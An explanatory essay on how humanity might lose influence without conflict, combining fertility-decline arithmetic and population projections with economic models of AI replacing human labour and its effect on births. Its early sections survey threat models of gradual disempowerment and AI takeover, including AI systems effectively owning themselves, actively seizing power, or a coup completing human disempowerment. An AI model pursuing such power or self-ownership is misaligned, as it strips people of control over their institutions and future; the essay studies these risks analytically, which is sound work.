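# Human Disempowerment Through Demographic and Economic Decline Without Conflict

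## What does it mean for humanity to lose influence without a conflict?

Human disempowerment without conflict is a scenario in which people decline in number and lose economic importance and political influence without anyone attacking, overthrowing or coercing them. Falling birth rates across most of the world contribute to it, and so does artificial intelligence (AI), which is taking over work that until recently only people could do.

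In a hypothetical rich country some decades from now, women have a little over one child each, so every generation is not much more than half the size of the one before. Schools close for lack of pupils. Machines grow the food, write the software and run the hospitals, where patients turn down human surgeons because the machines make fewer mistakes. Most adults have no job and live comfortably on dividends and a payment from the state. Elections take place on schedule, and the ministers who win them sign laws that AI systems drafted, because nobody on their staff could draft them as well or as fast. Nobody has lost a vote, a house or a legal right along the way, and most people would probably say that they live better than their parents did.

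### Four quantities

Whether the people of that country have lost influence depends on what one counts: the number of people, their share of all income, their share of all wealth, or their say in decisions. These don't have to rise and fall together.

Population size depends, after a long delay, on the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at today's birth rates for each age. The replacement rate is the total fertility rate that keeps a population steady without migration, about 2.1 in rich countries. According to PRB's *Beyond the Headlines*, the world average has dropped from about 4 to 2.2 in fifty years, and two-thirds of people now live in countries below 2.1. The worldwide replacement rate is higher than 2.1 because more children die young in poor countries. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate it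 at close to 2.20, in work covered by IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. Their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), concludes that humanity is probably below replacement as of 2026. In the United Nations' central projection, world fertility falls below replacement two decades from now.

Fewer births alone, though, don't reduce humanity's share of income, wealth or influence. If people did all the work and owned everything, a population of two billion would still have all three. Humanity's share falls only if something other than people gains part of it.

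Most people today live by working. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the paper that gave this family of scenarios its usual name, points out that the share of national income paid to people for work has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. This is called the labour share. The rest goes to the owners of capital, which includes machines, buildings, land, software and anything else that earns a return.

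Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all the economically valuable work people do, and compute is the computing capacity available to run it. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo treats AGI as a recipe for turning compute into work. In his model, people still earn wages after AGI arrives, and average wages are higher than before, because replacing a worker uses compute that could have done something else. But the cost of that compute also caps wages, so they fall behind an economy that grows as fast as its compute. Suppose, for illustration, that total output grows a hundredfold while the total wage bill only doubles and nobody's pay falls. Labour's share of income would still drop from 60% to 1.2%.

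Even then, someone receives the other 98.8%. If people own the data centres, all income still goes to people, though perhaps very unevenly, so a labour share close to zero is compatible with a human income share of 100%. The distinction matters because it moves the question from wages to wealth. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would reliably protect people. They raise the possibility that some AI systems will in effect own themselves, and they cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs whose fortunes came from new sources.

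Having a say in decisions is the hardest of the four to define. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable definition of control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Holding resources does not guarantee this ability. In the paper's example, a farmer who cannot cook stays hungry after a great harvest. Under this definition, people can also lose control without any AI gaining it, because enough disruption leaves nobody with that ability.

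Formal authority can also outlast real power. British officials still collect taxes in the name of a king who has no say over how the government spends them. People who write about gradual disempowerment like this example, and it illustrates well how authority can become nominal, but it's a rather poor precedent for that happening peacefully. Charles I was executed during the transition, and other kings gave up power because they could see what had happened to him.

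### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues offer an explanation for why people's income, wealth and influence might all shrink together. They start from the observation that economies, states and cultures mostly produce outcomes people want, which is called societal alignment. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also bring it about without trying, because firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a harmful ideology needs living people to carry it. In the paper's example, a cup of coffee reaches a customer because strangers, from farmers to baristas, earn their living by getting it there, and the customer can pay because she earns a living too.

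Suppose AI offers a cheaper and better substitute for the person at each of these points. A firm that insists on human staff loses to one that doesn't. A government that raises its revenue from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or consult them. Investors and students see which skills will soon be worthless and stop paying to develop them, which speeds up the substitution. As institutions need people less, the unplanned pressure to serve them fades. Deliberate pressure weakens too, because strikes and boycotts have little force when nobody depends on the workers or shoppers involved. Trouble in one institution can spread to the others. Eventually, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. Because keeping humans alive takes land and energy that have other uses, *Gradual Disempowerment* considers extinction a plausible last step.

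The computer scientist David Duvenaud, one of those authors, told 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He expects competition to be the main force displacing people. In his example of the unwanted surgeon, once machines operate more safely, a hospital that lets a human operate looks reckless, however fond of humans everyone may be.

The historical half of the argument has some support. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) attributes the golden age of the past two centuries to labour having become the scarce factor in production, with average returns to labour rising to about twenty times subsistence. Rentier states, which live mainly on resource income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens' work, tend to be less answerable to those citizens. The forward-looking half is much harder to check. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that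 the unplanned kind of alignment is difficult to appreciate because no one has ever seen it absent. For the same reason, no one has measured how much of the good behaviour of institutions it accounts for. Removing institutions' need for people would be a disaster if most of that behaviour comes from the need, but the loss might be modest if elections, courts and habit would maintain most of it by themselves. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this literature, identifies another shared assumption, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence.

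### Rich on one per cent, or destitute on it

The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay well off while their share of resources and decisions shrinks. In the absolute case, they can no longer meet their basic needs or affect the decisions that govern them.

The country with the closing schools is a case of relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural form of this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America today, who produce more elaborate traditional art than before and reach wider audiences with it, but remain marginal within the states around them. Absolute disempowerment might come about because AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. But they also liken it to the life of cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.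 Under this definition, a population that is well fed but has no say at all is absolutely disempowered.

Others have used the word less carefully. The philosopher Leonard Dung has argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and the AI researcher Matthew Barnett objected that Dung's term covered two very different futures. In the first, humans receive less than 1% of world income but live very well and are treated decently. In the second, they are permanently poor and oppressed. Barnett finds the first acceptable and thinks it is roughly the default outcome, while he considers the second worse and less likely. He worried that the argument could show only that something in this range will happen, but still cause alarm because the range includes the worst case. Dung conceded that he could have defined the notion more clearly, and said he had meant something close to the second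 future, namely perpetual oppression or extinction.

Barnett is right that the single word hides the difference, and a little arithmetic shows where it lies. Average income per person equals people's share of income, times total output, divided by the number of people:

income per person = (share × output) ÷ population

If humanity's share of income falls from 100% to 1% and the population halves, the average person could be richer or poorer than today, depending on how much output grows. A thousandfold increase in output would make the average person twenty times richer, while a tenfold increase would leave them with a fifth of today's income. Predicting which of Barnett's futures is on the way therefore requires knowing the size of the economy and the population as well as the income share. In practice, it also requires knowing the prices of food, housing and energy, which an average expressed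 in today's money may conceal.

Barnett's rich future is also incomplete, because it specifies an income share and a standard of living but not who owns the wealth or who decides. People who "are generally treated well" may be owners who insist on it or dependants who happen to be lucky. The owners can do something if the treatment gets worse. Barnett has since gone further, arguing in a comment under Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment* that a gradual and peaceful loss of power could even be good, which is a claim about value and needs its own defence.

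*Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses "disempowerment" in another sense. It applies "situational disempowerment" to individual chatbot users, such as those whose picture of reality becomes distorted, and treats the kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe as more permanent, structural and pervasive.

Adam Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* distinguishes two senses of power. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, and power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Only illegitimate power-over has to come at someone's expense. When a researcher cures cancer, for example, she gains wealth and her patients gain health, so both can do more. It therefore doesn't follow from "AI systems will become very powerful" that "humans will become powerless". The premise is about power-to, and the conclusion would follow only if the premise were about power-over.

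Bales names three ways people could lose out. Domination means someone holds illegitimate power over them. Incapacitation means they lose the power to build a decent daily life, with food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement means humanity lacks influence over the shape of civilisation. He gives an example that is almost entirely disenfranchisement: humans keep most of Earth's resources and flourish there, but have no say in the civilisation that AI systems run across the rest of the Milky Way. Some people would not call that disempowerment. Bales leaves the question somewhat open because he thinks the choice of label is hard to separate from the judgement of whether the outcome is bad.

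Barnett's rich humanity closely resembles this case. It is not incapacitated, but it may well be disenfranchised. Whether it is also dominated depends on what counts as domination, which political philosophers dispute. On Philip Pettit's influential view, the ability to control people at will counts as domination even if nobody ever uses it, so the fact that no one in the prosperous country has been forced to do anything doesn't show that its people are free.

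None of Bales's three forms depends on population size. A humanity of a hundred million people could be free, capable and fully in charge. If population decline is a loss, it is either a separate loss or one that matters because of its effects on people's income, wealth and say in decisions.

### How this differs from a takeover and from ageing

Bales defines an AI takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, humanity loses influence without any such seizure, as people and organisations follow their ordinary incentives. This requires neither scheming AI nor a sudden leap in capability, and every AI system involved might be doing what its operator asked. Bales allows for something similar in his footnotes, where many systems with modest goals could together disenfranchise humanity without any of them aiming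 to, but he sets the possibility aside as too complex for his paper. An expert report that IISD summarises also separates the two kinds of risk, listing possible loss of control under malfunctions, and labour market effects and risks to human autonomy under systemic risks.

In practice, humanity may lose influence through both gradual decline and force. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the most likely course is a mixture, in which gradual disempowerment goes on for a while, much of the military perhaps becomes automated, and then a coup or some unfamiliar kind of cartel government quickly completes the disempowerment. The wholly peaceful version is a limiting case, but it is worth studying because if humanity can lose its influence even without conflict, preventing coups won't be enough.

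Unlike a takeover, a slow loss of influence has no date, which makes it hard to say when delegation has gone too far. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if humanity loses both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic means of getting it back. This could happen while people survive and prosper. By this standard, a country that has delegated a great deal to AI systems may have lost nothing permanently if it could still replace them and has people who would know how to manage afterwards.

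Ordinary population ageing also brings falling births and empty classrooms. But over the next few decades, Pritchett, in *Fertility, ageing and the demographic gap, and modes of labor mobility*, expects the main challenge in most countries to be a change in the mix of ages more than a fall in total numbers. Where fertility dropped early, the old will increase and the young will decrease until the ratio of young to old is lower than in any human population on record. This makes workers scarce, because pensioners need nurses and governments need taxpayers. The country in this scenario would run out of jobs only if demand for human work fell faster than the supply of workers.

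## How fast does a population shrink when birth rates stay low?

If a country's total fertility rate stays at 1.5 and the replacement rate is 2.1, each generation of births will be about 0.71 times the size of the one before (1.5 ÷ 2.1). At a fertility rate of 0.8, which is roughly South Korea's, the multiplier is 0.38.

| Generation | Yearly births at a rate of 1.5 | Yearly births at a rate of 0.8 |
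|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 714 | 381 |
| 2 | 510 | 145 |
| 3 | 364 | 55 |
| 4 | 260 | 21 |

Mothers are on average about 30 when they give birth, so four generations take about 120 years. In that time, yearly births fall by about three-quarters in a country with a fertility rate of 1.5 children per woman, and by 98% in a country with a rate of 0.8. Births halve every 62 years at a rate of 1.5, every 37 years at 1.2 and every 22 years at 0.8.

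The rule is crude, but it agrees well with a full projection. In *Long-term population projections*, Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023) followed each age group in each country in five-year steps. They used the United Nations' figures up to 2100, then assumed that every country would gradually move to a common fertility rate. If that rate is 1.2, the East Asian average when they wrote, the world's population falls to a billion in 2340 and half a billion in 2380. It therefore halves in 40 years, compared with 37 under the rule. If the rate is 1.5, the population reaches a billion 60 years later and half a billion 90 years later than it does at 1.2.

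### Why the fall comes late

Births can drop for decades before the population does, which demographers call population momentum. China recorded 7.92 million births in 2025. If that number never changed and everyone lived to 79, the country would eventually have about 625 million people (7.92 million × 79). It has 1.4 billion because most of them were born in years with far more births, and they will live for a long time yet. The decline so far is small. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) puts it at 3.4 million people in 2025, about a quarter of one per cent. According to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024), the UN expects China to have 633 million people by 2100.

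In East Asia, populations began to shrink 30 to 40 years after fertility fell below replacement. The economist Weil (2024) recounts in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely* that Japan's fertility fell below replacement in 1974, but deaths did not overtake births until 2005 and the population began to shrink only in 2012. South Korea's fertility fell below replacement in 1985, and its population peaked in 2020. For China, the dates were 1992 and 2022.

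Longer lives delay the decline further, but each gain in life expectancy does so only once. If life expectancy rises from 80 to 100, each generation lives a quarter longer, and the population is at least a quarter larger than it would otherwise be. But each generation is still smaller than the last by the same factor. Spears and colleagues already assume that life expectancy will eventually reach 100, and raising it to 120 barely changes their results.

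Migration can completely offset the decline in a single country, but not in the world as a whole. Deaths have exceeded births in Germany for decades, yet its population still grows because people move there.

Momentum can also prolong a decline. Once a population has been shrinking for a while, it has few young women, so a return to 2.1 children each doesn't stop the decline straight away. Spears and colleagues estimate that the world's population would settle at about 8 billion if birth rates start back towards replacement in 2125, but at between 2 and 4 billion if they start in 2175.

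Jesús Fernández-Villaverde told the journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, that 200 more years at a fertility rate of 0.8, without immigration, would take Thailand from 63 million people to 2 million. The arithmetic above gives a much lower figure. Two hundred years is 6.7 generations, and if each is 0.38 times the size of the last, about 0.16% of the population remains, or 100,000 people. That ignores momentum. If Thailand instead starts from a steady population in which everyone lives to 80, the people alive in year 200 were born in year 120 or later, and there are about half a million of them.

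Either way, 2 million is too high. Falling from 63 million to 2 million in 200 years takes five halvings, or one every 40 years, which is the pace Spears and colleagues found for 1.2 births per woman. At 0.8, Thailand would reach 2 million in about 155 years, even with population momentum. The claim therefore understates the decline, although the main uncertainty is whether any country would keep the same birth rate for two centuries.

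### The newest projections and birth counts

*World Population Prospects 2024*, the UN Population Division's current flagship projection, projects that the world population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then slip to 10.2 billion by 2100. It estimates an 80% chance that the population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect world population to peak lower and earlier than the UN does, at about 9 billion around 2056, IntelliNews reports. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that world fertility probably first fell below replacement in 2023, and that it fell again in 2024 and 2025. His best evidence is that the UN has been overestimating births. In recent data, 37 countries recorded a total of 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. His estimate is weakest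 for sub-Saharan Africa, where fertility is highest and records are worst, and he accepts that better data might move the year fertility fell below replacement to 2022 or 2024.

World fertility is so close to the worldwide replacement rate that the exact year it drops below depends on the second decimal place of the estimate. That year hardly affects the size of the population in 2100, which depends more on how far fertility falls afterwards. Fernández-Villaverde's forecast of that fall is nearly the same as the UN's low-fertility scenario, so he disagrees with the UN mainly about which of its scenarios is most likely.

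Population projections diverge widely after 2100. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), from IIASA, a research institute in Austria, describes a projection by Samir KC that runs to 2300. In the central scenario, fertility settles at 1.75 children per woman and the population falls by 58% after 2100, to about 4.2 billion by 2300. The other scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. The highest is 1.6 times the lowest in 2100, but 16 times the lowest by 2300.

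*Births* (Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory, 2026) reports a provisional count of 3,606,400 births in the United States in 2025, 1% fewer than in 2024. A Wall Street Journal calculation, cited by To Vima, puts the total fertility rate at 1.57, which makes each generation about three-quarters the size of the last. NPR's *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* (2026) reports that the fall would have been steeper if women over 30 had not been having more children.

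South Korea's total fertility rate rose two years in a row, from 0.72 in 2023 to around 0.8. This may mean less than it seems to, because the rate only measures births in a single year. It falls when women postpone having children and recovers when those children are born, even if nobody ends up with a larger family. Geruso and Spears (2026) argue in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* that government incentives can likewise change the yearly rate a lot without much changing how many children women have over their lives.

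Figures for how many children women have over their lifetimes take decades to collect, but they aren't distorted when women delay births, and they show little sign of recovery. *With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears, 2023) counts 27 countries with good records where the lifetime average has fallen below 1.9 children for some group of women born since 1950. The average has not risen back above 2 in any of them.

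No obvious mechanism would push a low birth rate back up. Weil points out that for most of history, shortage kept population nearly constant, because more people meant less food each, and poorer people had fewer surviving children. In rich countries today, a smaller population doesn't lead to more births. Sawyer (2026), in *New Paper*, reproduces the conclusion of Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, who guess that long-run rates will be near 1 child per woman in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe. They add that AI or a change in the make-up of the population could alter all of this.

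Over a few decades, such forecasts are more reliable for total population than for births. In 1990 the UN projected 8.5 billion people for 2025, and Geruso and Spears expected that projection to be off by only 3.6%. But UN demographers expected 350,000 births in South Korea in 2023, and there were 230,000. Totals are easier to predict because most of the people counted in them are already alive. An error in predicting births takes a lifetime to fully affect the total.

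### Could low fertility end in extinction?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the idea that underpopulation could drive humanity extinct "100% false". Part of his case relies on outdated projections in which the population grows until about 2100 and then takes centuries to fall below its present level. In KC's central scenario, the population falls below its present level around the middle of the 22nd century, if it declines at an even pace after 2100.

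Alexander's point about timescales is stronger. A population must halve about twenty times to fall from 10 billion to 10,000, which would take some 800 years at a worldwide fertility rate of 1.2 children per woman and closer to 1,400 years at 1.5. He thinks AI or the genetic engineering of intelligence will almost certainly have transformed the world long before then, and he gives a 5–10% chance that neither arrives by 2100.

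Geruso and Spears don't expect low birth rates alone to cause extinction either. They worry that humanity could become small enough for some other disaster to wipe it out. At a fertility rate of 1.2, yearly births drop below 10 million around 2280, and they estimate that births were last that low around 800 BCE. Their claim differs from the one Alexander rejects and is harder to settle. People survived for most of their history in smaller numbers than that, but they didn't have power grids and vaccine factories to run.

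There is also reason to think the decline would eventually reverse. The Amish, a religious community in North America that avoids much modern technology, have about seven children per family and double in number every 20 years. Alexander calculates that if this growth continued, they would be as numerous as the rest of the American population around 2250.

That date is easy to check. A group of 400,000 people that doubles every 20 years would need about ten doublings, or 200 years, to reach 430 million, Alexander's figure for the rest of the United States. It would take about 70 more years to reach 4.2 billion, the population in KC's central scenario for 2300.

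But if nobody joins from outside, the group grows only through the children who stay. *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022) shows that the group's growth factor per generation is then the share of children who stay, multiplied by the number of daughters per woman relative to replacement. The group shrinks if this factor is below 1. The next table applies the formula to the group of 400,000, using 30-year generations and invented combinations of family size and the share of children who stay.

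| Children per woman | Share who stay | Growth per generation | Time to reach 430 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 85% | ×2.83 | about 200 years |
| 5 | 75% | ×1.79 | about 360 years |
| 4 | 60% | ×1.14 | about 1,570 years |
| 2.5 | 80% | ×0.95 | never |

A group averaging seven children per woman can lose more than two-thirds of each generation and still grow, but at 2.5 children per woman, losing one in five is enough to stop its growth.

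A high-fertility group doesn't necessarily stop a population from shrinking, even if it gains recruits from outside. In one example from Arenberg and colleagues, women in the group have 1.2 daughters on average, and other women have a third of a daughter. Four-fifths of the group's children stay in it, and a quarter of everyone else's children join. The whole population still shrinks by about 1% a generation.

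Large families are also getting smaller in most places studied. Arenberg and colleagues examined 48 countries, most of them developing, and found falling fertility in 46. Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but lifetime fertility fell by about a fifth in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. Geruso and Spears cite simulations by Warren in which a small group with very high fertility takes around seven centuries to have a major effect on world population.

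However, this evidence covers countries and broad religious categories, not small, strict communities like the Amish, who have kept having large families while everyone around them stopped. No one knows whether they could still do so as a nation of hundreds of millions, without enough farmland for everyone.

Selection is therefore a poor basis for predicting the population in 2200, but a fairly good reason to doubt that humanity will go extinct. Humanity would die out from low fertility alone only if every group on Earth, including any that formed along the way, stayed below the threshold for many centuries.

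### Generations against years

Everyone who will be 25 or older in 2051 is already alive, so future birth rates can't change the size of that group by then. Only deaths and migration can. Even on Fernández-Villaverde's figures, the world has more people in the early 2050s than it has now.

AI can change the demand for human work far more quickly than low birth rates can shrink a population. At a steady fertility rate of 1.5 children per woman, births fall by about 1.1% a year, and at 0.8 they fall by about 3.2%. If AI halved the labour share of income within a decade, that share would fall by about 7% a year, and the fall would affect people already working instead of a generation that has yet to grow up.

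If people lose most of their economic importance in the next few decades, low birth rates will probably not be the main cause. If the prosperous country with the closing schools had a fertility rate of 2.1, its classrooms would stay full and its hospitals would still replace their surgeons, but capable machines could still take over people's work. With a rate of 1.2 and no capable machines, its population would age and then shrink, but people would still do all the work and run everything. Low fertility could still contribute in particular countries, especially in East Asia, where populations have already begun to shrink and a shortage of workers might change how quickly employers adopt machines.

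Depopulation would matter more if AI progress stalled for a century, because the population would have more time to shrink before technology brought abundance. Geruso and Spears describe a possible race between technological abundance and depopulation, and they aren't confident about which would win.

Low fertility is more plausible as an accompaniment to lost influence, and its slowness makes it harder to undo. A population that has halved would need about 120 years at 2.5 children per woman to return to its former size, and none of the 27 countries in Geruso and Spears's count has so far returned to a rate above 2.

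## Would cheap machine labour lead people to have more children or fewer?

Population projections mostly extend past trends in birth rates. AI could break those trends because it affects both parents' earnings and the cost of raising a child.

Economists began to treat family size as an economic choice in 1960, when Gary Becker tried to explain why families had fewer children as countries industrialised. People usually buy more of almost everything as they get richer, yet families went from having five or six children to having two or three. *The economics of fertility*, a 2023 survey by Doepke, Hannusch and colleagues, traces the economists' answer to two costs. The first is what parents spend on each child. Becker thought of parents as choosing both how many children to have and how much to invest in each, above all in schooling. If richer parents want a bigger bedroom and a longer education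 for every child, each extra child costs them more, and they may well have fewer. The second is the opportunity cost of children, which is the earnings parents give up because an hour with a child is usually an hour without pay.

A pay rise has two opposite effects on births. The household can afford more children, which economists call the income effect. But every hour at home now costs more in lost pay, so children become more expensive relative to things that take less time, which is the substitution effect. Money that arrives without work, such as a dividend, has only the income effect. Where the mother looks after the children, a rise in the father's pay also has mainly the income effect, and Doepke and colleagues report that births usually rise when men's incomes go up and nothing else in the family changes.

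Economic growth has so far made most people richer by raising their wages. Cheap machine labour might lower wages and raise capital income instead, so the long history of people in richer countries having fewer children is a poor guide to how machine labour would affect birth rates.

### A small model

Suppose a household would earn a wage *w* if it spent all its time at work, and also receives *d* in capital income or transfers. Its full income is *w* + *d*. Each child takes a fraction *κ* of the household's time and an amount *g* of money, so a child costs *κw* + *g*. If the household always spends a share *s* of its full income on children, then the number of children times the cost of each must equal *s*(*w* + *d*), and the number is

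n = s(w + d) ÷ (κw + g)

In the next table, today's wage is 1 and the other values are invented but not unreasonable: *s* = 0.3, *κ* = 0.15 and *g* = 0.05. In the last three rows, machines have pushed the wage down to a tenth of today's level.

| Case | w | d | Cost of a child | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Other people get the machines' income | 0.1 | 0 | 0.065 | 0.46 |
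| The household gets back a quarter of its lost pay | 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.065 | 1.5 |
| The household gets back all of it | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.065 | 4.6 |

The same collapse in wages can cut births by more than two-thirds or triple them, depending on who receives the machines' income. Without compensation, the household's income falls by 90%, but the cost of a child falls by only two-thirds because food and housing don't get cheaper when the parents' pay drops. With full compensation, the household is as rich as before and has far more time, while a child costs a third as much. In this example, replacing only a quarter of the lost pay is enough for the household to go on having as many children as before.

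The number of births also depends on how the payout is distributed. If a tenth of households received all the machines' income, the formula would give each of them 42 children, who would take up six times as many hours as the household has. If these households had five children each and everyone else had 0.46, the average would be about 0.9. Concentrated ownership would therefore mean few births even in a very rich society.

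Even 4.6 is probably too high. It requires people to keep spending 30% of their full income on children however cheap children become, and many people want only two. The formula also values parents' time only at their wage. When wages are close to zero, parents lose almost no pay by spending an afternoon with a toddler, but they still give up time they might have spent sleeping or with friends.

Machines could also change the time (*κ*) and money (*g*) that a child takes. If household robots halved both, births would double at any wage. Something similar may have happened during the baby boom of the 1940s and 1950s. Doepke and colleagues describe research that credits washing machines and refrigerators with part of the boom, because they freed time for children. Other economists doubt that the effect was large, since the spread of appliances and electricity across US counties doesn't predict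 what happened to births. The money cost could instead rise. If fully compensated households bid against each other for homes near good schools until *g* quadrupled, the 4.6 children would fall to 1.4.

### Mothers, fathers and couples

The effect also depends on whose work the machines replace. In a version of the model that Doepke and colleagues present, mothers do all the childcare and children cost only time, so births depend on the ratio of men's pay to women's. If women earn 80% of what men earn and AI halves only women's pay, births rise by 56%. If AI instead lowers men's pay to match women's, births fall by 11%. If AI cuts both by the same percentage, births don't change.

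There is some historical evidence that poor job prospects for women can raise births. Millions of American women took jobs during the Second World War, and many stayed on afterwards. Women who came of age in the 1950s found those jobs taken, earned less as a result, married earlier and had children sooner. Doepke and other colleagues have argued that this was a major cause of the baby boom, and countries that stayed neutral in the war had a much smaller boom or none. But poor job prospects can also lower births. American women who enter adulthood when unemployment is high go on to have fewer children, mainly because more of them never have any. Until the pandemic, recent US recessions hit men's jobs harder than women's, so families lost income while mothers' time stayed as valuable as before.

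The formula describes a household that already exists, but people first have to find a partner. Adserà cites a large body of research linking automation, and the mid-level jobs lost to it, to falling births and to changes in who forms couples. A payout to couples would do little for people who never find a partner.

### An economy with AI capital in it

The small model takes wages and capital income as given. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) calculates them together with births. It uses an overlapping-generations model, in which each generation works and then retires while the next one works. Workers choose how much to consume and save and how many children to have. Each child takes 19.5% of a worker's time, a figure Yango picks so that households settle at two children. Firms combine ordinary capital, human labour and AI capital, and households' savings pay for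 both kinds of capital.

The main unknown is the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Yango's baseline is 2, so if AI becomes 10% cheaper relative to workers, firms use about 20% more AI per worker.

He then simulates a temporary rise of roughly 1% in AI productivity. The return on AI capital rises by 0.43%, output by 0.11% and wages by 0.027%, while births rise only marginally. A similar-sized increase in how long retirees live has a much larger effect on births, lowering them by about 0.2%, because workers save more for a longer old age.

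In this model, AI raises wages by making each worker more productive and lowers them by taking over tasks. The first effect is larger as long as the elasticity is below about 3.03, which is 1 divided by ordinary capital's share of income (0.33). Between 1 and 3.03, wages rise but the labour share falls. With the baseline elasticity, 10% more AI capital raises output by 1.4% and wages by 0.35%, and lowers the labour share by about 1% of its value. Above 3.03, wages fall and Yango concludes that the effect on births also reverses, though he considers such a high elasticity empirically implausible.

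His conclusion about births doesn't follow from his own equations. The household in his appendix obeys the formula above with *g* = 0 and *s* of about 0.35, and when children cost only time, the formula simplifies to

n = (s ÷ κ) × (1 + d ÷ w)

Births then depend on the ratio of the household's other income to its wage. If other income stays the same, a pay cut raises births and a pay rise lowers them. The small increase in births that Yango attributes to higher wages can therefore only come from other income growing faster than wages. His simulations match the formula better than they match his text. As he raises the elasticity to 10, the effect on births shrinks almost to zero but doesn't become clearly negative. With his numbers, births can't drop below about 1.8 per household, however little workers earn.

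Adding a money cost for children removes that floor, so births collapse in the small model when wages fall and nobody compensates the household. Sequeira (2023), who modelled a 10% rise in robot productivity, also treats the case without fixed child costs separately. Children need food and housing, so a model without such costs is least reliable when workers become poor.

In Yango's simulation, consumption rises mostly among retirees, because they hold more of the wealth. If people past childbearing age own most of the capital, a boom in capital income will do little to raise births until they give some of it to their children or a government taxes it.

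The sizes of his effects are less trustworthy than their directions. He assumes that ordinary capital wears out at 8% per period, which is a typical rate for a year, but each period in his model lasts half an adult life. We also can't learn much from a temporary 1% shock about a world in which wages fall by 90%.

### Is the threshold out of reach?

To show that 3.03 is implausible, Yango cites estimates that mostly lie between 0.4 and 0.7, with the highest at about 1.3. All of them concern ordinary capital. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which uses some of the same estimates, cautions that they don't measure substitution by AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that economy-wide figures combine too many kinds of capital to be informative about AI replacing workers in particular firms. An excavator replaces men with shovels but still needs a driver,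 so even very cheap excavators leave some demand for labour, whereas an AI system that does a whole job needs no operator.

The best evidence on machines that work by themselves gives a much higher elasticity. In *The Future of Labor*, Cheng, Drozd and colleagues (2021) estimate that it is between 3 and 4.5, and they prefer 3.8, which is above Yango's threshold. They used a survey of 1,618 Chinese manufacturers. Local governments subsidised industrial robots and computer-controlled machine tools at rates that differed between cities and industries, so the researchers could separate the effect of cheaper automation from other effects, such as growing demand for a firm's products.

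But their figure applies only to firms that were already automating. In the wider economy, workers can move to the many jobs where robots are not yet useful. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found that AI strongly replaced workers in individual tasks but had only modest effects on total employment, partly because firms that adopted AI grew and hired. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) found that firms which had relied heavily on online freelancers replaced each dollar of that spending with about three cents of spending on AI, though Stevens warns against applying this result to the whole economy.

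The threshold is also not firm. The 3.03 figure assumes an elasticity of 1 between ordinary capital and the combination of labour and AI. Yango shows that the general threshold is 3.03 times that elasticity. With the estimates he cites for ordinary capital, 0.5 to 0.7, the threshold drops to between 1.5 and 2.1, close to his baseline of 2. He acknowledges that his baseline would exceed the threshold if the elasticity were below about two-thirds, but he still calls the reversal implausible in his conclusion. That is too strong even for existing technology, and estimates from the era of machines such as excavators are hardly evidence about AI that can replace whole jobs.

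Exceeding the threshold might not lower wages, because the effect also depends on the rest of the model. In Restrepo's model, average wages rise even though people and compute eventually become perfect substitutes. Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that more automation would raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. If they are right, the small model predicts only a slight increase in births, from 1.5 children to 1.7 when wages double and nothing else changes.

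### Do births recover once people are rich enough?

Some people expect a larger recovery in births. They argue that births follow a U-shape, falling as poor societies grow richer and rising again once people earn enough to work less and enjoy family life. If so, an AI boom could make everyone rich enough for births to rise.

Some data do show this pattern. Doepke and colleagues find that in the 1970s and early 1980s, the richer members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had fewer children. The correlation between income and fertility turned positive in 1987 and was still positive in their latest figures. In the United States, the most educated women used to have the fewest children, but those with postgraduate degrees now have more than those who stopped at a bachelor's degree. There is a similar upturn in France and Germany, but not in Italy or Spain, or among Black women in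 the United States.

Even in the small model, births climb from 1.5 towards 2 as wages grow, because the money cost of a child matters less. They never pass 2 because children still take time.

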